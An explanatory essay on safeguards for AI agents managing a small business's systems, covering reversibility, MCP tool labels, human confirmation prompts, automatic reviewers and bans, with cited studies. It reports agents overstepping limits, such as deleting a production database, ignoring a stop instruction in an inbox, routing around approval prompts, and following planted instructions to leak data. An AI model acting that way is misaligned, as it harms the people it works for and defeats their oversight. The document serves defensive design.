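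A *dry run* shows what a command would do without running it. It is most useful for catching a command that covers too much, such as one that would delete 87 tables when only one was intended. However, the preview can be incomplete, and the system can change before the real run. Terraform reduces the second risk by saving a plan and later executing exactly that plan, or refusing if its state file has changed since. Trofimov and Novikov also suggest letting an agent reserve something with a hold that expires unless somebody confirms it.

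*Separate backups* protect against a credential that can delete both the data and the copies stored with it. The shop owner could keep hers with another company, under a login that the agent never sees. The nightly job should be allowed to add copies but not to delete or overwrite them. Some storage services offer a retention lock, which prevents even the account owner from deleting a copy before a set date. She has to pay for a second account and protect another set of customer data. If she restores from a backup, she loses any changes made since the last copy. A retention lock can also stop her from erasing a customer's data when the law requires it.

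None of these methods can repair physical damage such as a burst pipe. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat recovery as a separate requirement because physical actions are "typically irreversible". In a house, it is better to limit the effects of an action beforehand, for example with a thermostat that never lets the temperature fall below 7 degrees or a door that locks itself after a minute.

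### Giving agents only reversible actions

If undoing is so useful, an owner might give her agent only actions that she can undo. The appeal is that she doesn't have to predict which mistake the agent will make or whether someone will manipulate it. Abdelwahab describes Railway's philosophy in similar terms, as one where every action is undoable. The proposal rests on four premises:

1. Somebody can tell in advance which actions are reversible.
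2. If every action is reversible, so is any series of them.
3. Someone will notice a mistake while it is still reversible.
4. The actions that remain are enough for useful work.

The first premise is close to the view in *Revisable by Design* (2026), which assigns each action a reversibility class and each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1. According to the paper, the agent's tools determine this ratio before the task begins.

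The same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. Turning off the heating is harmless in summer but may not be in winter. Waghmare and Sufi tested closing browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. They also found that the documented way to undo a git commit, which records a version of some code, loses information if the user was merging two versions at the time.

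People can also disagree about how to classify a tool. Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, his ratings matched the draft list for only 75. He rated 67 of the other 73 as less reversible than they were in the draft. A cautious owner can treat every doubtful action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does with tools it doesn't recognise, but then the agent can do less.

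The premise about series of actions fails more seriously, because one step can remove what makes another reversible. Suppose the hosting account keeps backups for 30 days. The agent shortens this to one day to save money, a setting the owner could change back. Overnight the host deletes the older copies. Two days later the agent empties the orders table, which seems safe because backups exist. Nobody notices the missing orders until the following evening, when the only remaining backup is one made after the table was emptied.

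Many small edits can also make a change irreversible. If a service stores only the last 50 versions of a configuration, 51 edits remove the original from the history.

A short series of actions can also be irreversible without destroying anything. An attacker could have the agent change the mail record, wait for a password reset link, and then have the agent change the record back. Each change is easy to reverse, and the records end up as they were, but the attacker still has the link. Trofimov and Novikov describe an accidental version, in which an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

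The last premise also looks doubtful. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft list, 203 of the 536 tools change something, but only 31 of those are restorable, while 115 are irreversible. An agent limited to restorable changes would therefore lose about 85 percent of the tools that change anything. The shop owner's agent could dim lamps and edit drafts, but it could not repair her mail.

The proposal is still a good default for unsupervised work if the owner adds two restrictions. The agent should have no control over anything that makes its other actions reversible, including backups, retention periods, logs and automatic renewal. There should also be a limit on how many changes it can make before someone reviews them. Irreversible actions need a different safeguard, such as a person's approval.

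### MCP's labels for destructive tools

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach labels, called *annotations*, to its tools. MCP's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines four that describe what a tool does, and specifies what a client should assume when a server omits one.

| Label | Meaning when true | If missing, assume |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | True |
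| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

A client that follows the protocol's cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. But the "destructive" label doesn't show whether an action can be undone. Moving a file to the trash is destructive, though the owner can restore it. Publishing a customer's address in a new TXT record only adds data, so a server can correctly label the tool non-destructive, even though people may copy the address before the record is deleted. A tool that buys domains can be labelled non-destructive for the same reason. Contributors to the protocol have proposed a separate `reversibleHint` to record whether an action can be undone.

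Waghmare and Sufi compared the existing labels with their own draft classes for 481 tools. If a client trusted the labels, 20 tools that need approval under the draft would run without it, and 41 others would trigger unnecessary approval requests. No combination of labels can show that an action is reversible at a known cost.

A client should not trust reassuring labels from an unknown server, because the server's author writes them and nothing in the protocol checks them. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns in a post about annotations that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. If the client skips confirmation for read-only tools, the false label removes the step that might have stopped the deletion. The client can believe a label that marks a tool as dangerous, because a false one leads at most to an unnecessary question.

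An honest author can also get a label wrong, or forget to update it when the tool changes. Even a correct label does not stop a model from following planted instructions. The same post therefore recommends enforcing limits separately, for example by restricting the tool's network access.

The labels also affect behaviour less than their names suggest. The post says they are most commonly used for confirmation prompts, but Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the default behaviour of 41 open-source host programs and development kits and found that in 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to an ordinary call. Some always asked the user to confirm, but most never did.

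A label also applies to the whole tool rather than to a particular call, so Google's `run_home_actions` would have the same label whether it was dimming the hall lamp or turning off the heating in January.

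## Human confirmation: when it protects and when it does not

A *confirmation* is a step in which a person must approve a specific action before a service executes it. The shop owner might want one before her agent changes a mail record or deletes storage, because she could not fully undo a mistake with either. Many programs ask for approval in some form, but the question protects her only if it meets four conditions:

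- Software outside the model enforces it, so the action can't run without her answer, whatever the model has read.
- It covers one exact action on one exact target. If the agent changes the server name after she approves, the software has to ask again.
- It describes the action in terms she can judge, such as "all mail for example.com will go to a server you have never used".
- The agent cannot give the answer itself, as it can when a tool only requires `confirm: true`.

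An instruction in the prompt to "ask first" does not meet the first condition. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Consent at connection covers actions that nobody has proposed yet. When the shop owner approved the hub's login screen, she allowed a whole range of actions for months ahead. A report after an action ("I have updated your mail record") can help her start a repair within an undo window, but it comes too late to prevent the change.

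### The case for asking

Google added confirmations for sensitive actions after the calendar attack on Gemini, and Crane wants hosts to require them before deletions. The argument behind such proposals is that an agent can safely hold dangerous powers if a person approves each dangerous use. It depends on five premises:

1. Something recognises the risky action and holds it for approval.
2. The prompt describes the action truthfully.
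3. The person understands what the action would do.
4. The person pays attention.
5. The agent has no other way to carry out the action.

If all five are true, a harmful action runs only when a person knowingly chooses it. But if each held independently in nine out of ten dangerous cases, all five would hold together in only 59 percent of them.

### Recognising the action

In a smart home, a program could require the user's confirmation before turning on a heater but not a lamp. However, it may not be able to distinguish a heater on a smart plug from a lamp. To request confirmation at the right times, it would need information about what is plugged in, the weather and whether anyone is home.

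The program could instead ask about every action not known to be harmless. This might produce fewer questions than expected. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls, and about half came from software development, where people can undo most changes. The owner can also reduce the questions by telling the program once which plug has a heater on it. Each device she leaves unclassified adds prompts and makes her less likely to read the important one.

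### What the prompt leaves out

Suppose the agent asks, "May I fix your mail delivery?" and the owner says yes. She has approved the goal without seeing which DNS record the agent will change. If the model writes the description of the change, it will probably repeat any mistake it has made, and an agent following planted instructions can write something reassuring. The program around the model should therefore build the confirmation prompt from the tool call, showing the domain, the record type, and the old and new server names. It should also check that the call it sends is the one she approved. Researchers have found ways to manipulate approval dialogs so that the software executes something other than what the person approved.

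A confirmation prompt can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text planted in a vendor's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so the request doesn't reveal that the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

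Approving code raises the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that anyone who approves the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. If the shop owner approves "run the nightly backup" after the agent has edited the backup script, she doesn't know what the script will do.

Hossain and colleagues propose a separate monitor that records where each file came from. Its confirmation prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and one sentence on the combined effect. In their example, the user would read that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. They compared this prompt with three simpler ones. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

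| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may not add anything to a full log, since the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with either prompt. The better prompts also took about twice as long as the short description, and volunteers refused more of the legitimate requests.

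### Understanding it

Railway deleted the PocketOS database without asking anyone to confirm. If it had asked Crane to approve the deletion of volume `3d2c42fb-...`, the prompt would have been accurate, but he could easily have mistaken the volume for a staging copy, as the agent apparently did. He would have been very unlikely to approve a prompt to "delete the live database that your customers are using now".

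Plain wording does not solve this for everyone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code could rely on approval at first because most of its users are developers, who can read a command. Anthropic decided that typical users of Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, shouldn't be expected to judge such commands. It originally ran the Cowork agent inside a sealed virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one) that could open only the folders the user had chosen. Anthropic recommends a limit that is always on when users lack the expertise to approve exceptions.

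A business owner may not understand a deletion command, but she knows better than any developer whether she still needs the orders from 2023. A prompt that names the data and its date lets her use that knowledge. For a change to a mail record, she lacks a technical fact, so the prompt would have to show the name from her mail provider's current instructions next to the proposed one.

### Whether people read the prompts

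Claude Code used to ask before it ran most commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reader would have approved them too, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But people sometimes reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so this comparison doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

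Anthropic tested whether people refuse a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a prepared environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

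The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so an owner might check a command more carefully when it affects her shop. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with automatic review. Still, other evidence suggests that people tire of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of the 290 problem reports it analyses partly to automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners watched their agents depended on the risk they perceived, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were.

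As users gain experience, they partly replace approving each action with watching the agent. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Between the same two levels of experience, interruptions by the user rose from 5 to about 9 percent of turns. Watching works for a long job that starts to go wrong, but a deletion that takes nine seconds finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

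Yan studied people more like the shop owner. In an online simulation, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions. Twelve of them approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

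These participants, like the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, did far better than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that bad requests were common in both studies, and the participants knew their task was to judge them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones while they were busy with something else. The shop owner's situation in the evenings would be more like that of Anthropic's testers.

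### What happens with fewer prompts

The usual remedy for tired reviewers is to ask them less often. Anthropic built a *sandbox*, a restricted area where Claude Code can work without asking permission because it can't reach the network or change files elsewhere. This cut permission prompts by 84 percent, but Anthropic doesn't report whether users then read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Yan's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not improve their judgement. In one group, a model handled the routine actions and passed only ten to each participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, which was not visibly better than when people saw 18 prompts. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40 percent.

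The rules failed mainly because most of them still left the decision to a prompt. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted in the simulation, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. This rate may be high partly because anyone cautious enough to choose "never" was not asked about that kind of action. The study also took only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter. Fewer prompts probably do help over a long working day, but they don't make hasty people read each prompt carefully.

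### Another way to the same action

Railway's dashboard asks for confirmation before it deletes a project, as Abdelwahab notes, but the PocketOS agent sent its command through an interface that had no such step. An agent can likewise bypass an approval prompt in its own program if it can open a terminal and use a token it finds in a file. In a house, requiring approval to operate the front-door lock does not stop an existing automation from opening the door when a switch changes.

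An owner can't find every way an agent might bypass confirmation, but the service can require confirmation for the action itself. A hosting company could hold every deletion request, whichever program sent it, until the customer logs in separately and approves it. That would break scripts that delete old test servers every night. The company could avoid this by issuing two kinds of access token, one that permits direct deletion and one that only permits proposing a deletion. The agent would get the second kind, and the owner would have to keep the first kind off any computer where the agent can read files.

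### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and *c* the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the owner pays *c*, and the errors she misses still cost her *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is therefore better when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) credits the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with the expected-utility models that treat single decisions this way.

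Suppose the owner's time is worth 36 dollars an hour, or a cent a second. The prompts that stated the consequence took Hossain and colleagues' volunteers 33 seconds, so *c* is 33 cents. The losses below and the agent's 2 percent error rate for each kind of action are invented. The values of *d* are measured: 0.76 for volunteers with those prompts, and, for Anthropic's testers, 0.17 early in a session and 0.05 after 50 prompts. The last three columns give *p* × *d* × *L*.

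| Action | Loss if wrong | *d* = 0.76 | *d* = 0.17 | *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | $0.50 | $0.008 | $0.002 | $0.0005 |
| Restart the shop's website | $50 | $0.76 | $0.17 | $0.05 |
| Change the MX record | $2,000 | $30.40 | $6.80 | $2.00 |
| Delete the shop's storage | $50,000 | $760 | $170 | $50 |

Asking the owner about the lamp is never worth the 33 cents it costs. Asking about the restart is worth it only if she is attentive. Asking about the mail record or the storage is worth it even if she is very tired, because so much is at stake.

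The deletion is still unsafe even with the question. An attentive owner would face an expected loss of 240 dollars from each proposed deletion, and a tired one 950 dollars out of the original 1,000. An owner who can't accept that needs a smaller *L* (through a separate backup, for example) or an agent that cannot delete storage at all.

The cost of a prompt also includes its effect on later ones. If 50 questions about lamps lower *d* from 0.17 to 0.05, the expected benefit of the next deletion prompt falls from 170 to 50 dollars. That is a loss of 2.40 dollars per lamp question, about seven times the value of the time each one took. Anthropic's figures don't prove that the number of prompts alone caused the decline, but even a much smaller effect would count against asking about lamps. *c* should also include the cost of wrongly refusing requests, since a refused repair leaves the mail broken.

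In longer jobs, the owner also has to decide how often to check. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected time spent confirming, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work. With the scheduled checks, their 48 participants finished 13.5 percent sooner than when they checked only at the end, and 39 preferred the scheduled checks. The model suits jobs in which a mistake only wastes time, such as drafting a product page. The owner needs a check before an irreversible step, even if the model would schedule the next one later.

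### Second devices, typed names and second people

*Approval on a second device* deals with most of the technical weaknesses. For example, when the agent sends a new mail record to the DNS host, the host stores it without publishing it and sends the old and new values to the owner's phone. If she approves, the host publishes exactly the record it stored. The agent's token can't approve anything, even if it is stolen.

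Online payments in the European Union already work on a similar principle, since the customer's approval code is valid only for the amount and payee that the bank displayed. The second device has to be separate from anything the agent can access. If the host emails the approval link and the agent reads the owner's mail, the agent may be able to approve its own change. The owner may also approve a request on her phone without checking it. In 2022, an attacker with an Uber contractor's password sent login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one.

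Some services make people type the name of a resource before they delete it, as GitHub does with code repositories. This is deliberately slow and makes the person look at the target. If someone at PocketOS had had to type the name of the production volume, they might have noticed that the agent had confused it with staging. The method fails if the agent can complete the form itself, as an agent that controls a browser can. It also doesn't catch a wrong value entered in the right record.

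*Two-person approval* makes sense in a company where one employee might be careless, dishonest or tricked. If two people each catch an error with probability *d*, independently, at least one catches it with probability

1 − (1 − *d*)²

If two people checked independently and each caught the problem 13.6 percent of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, at least one of them would catch it only about 25 percent of the time. The actual figure may be lower, because each person may assume that the other has checked. The shop owner would also have to find a second person on a Sunday evening.

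A spending limit works without the user having to check each purchase. If the registrar enforces a cap of 20 dollars a month, the agent can't spend more, even if someone persuades it to try. This suits domain purchases better than asking the user to confirm each price, but it doesn't restrict free actions such as changing a mail record.

### Automatic review

Developers of coding agents increasingly use a second model to approve the agent's actions. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned, so neither those explanations nor text planted in the tool results can easily influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program hands the decision to the user.

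The main attraction of automatic review is that agents can work for hours without stopping. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version using a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would otherwise have interrupted the user. The reviewer refused seven, and in four of those cases the agent found another way to continue, so the user was interrupted three times.

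Published error rates vary enormously with the test.

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| The human testers in that study | 86.4% |
| OpenAI: synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
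| Outside test of Anthropic's auto mode: 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |

The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The 81 percent comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports a test of deliberately unclear requests about managing servers. Many risky changes in that test never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its own project unchecked. Such a test is a poor guide to ordinary use, but owners do write unclear requests, such as "clear out the old stuff".

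False alarms seem to be rare. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff.

All these tests concern coding agents. In the shop, an automatic reviewer would probably do well against an attack like the one on the boiler, since a user who types only "thanks" has not asked for heating. It would do worse with the wrong mail record, because the owner asked for a mail repair and nothing in the conversation shows that the server name in the agent's proposed change is out of date. Automatic review is better at catching actions that nobody requested than requested actions with a wrong value.

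In Anthropic's study, using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 percent with the reviewer alone to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught only six that the reviewer had let through. This comparison understates what a person who reads carefully and knows the system would catch, and both Anthropic and OpenAI leave some decisions to people. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user must approve each application before an agent may operate it on screen. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and don't expect such systems ever to offer guarantees.

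Owners may get automatic review without choosing it. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. An owner who connects her hub or DNS account through one of those apps may therefore see far fewer confirmation prompts than she expects, unless she changes the setting.

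### Forbidding the action

Google forbids agents to unlock doors through Home MCP, and such a ban does not weaken with repeated requests. Anthropic favours such limits for a similar reason, arguing that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail and that a firm boundary also makes it reasonable to supervise the agent less within it.

If the agent is banned from an action, the shop owner has to do it herself. This is a small inconvenience for storage deletion, since she may want to delete a volume only once or twice a year and can log in to do it. A ban on changing mail records would inconvenience her more, because the next time customers' messages bounce, the agent could find the fault but she would have to type in the correction.
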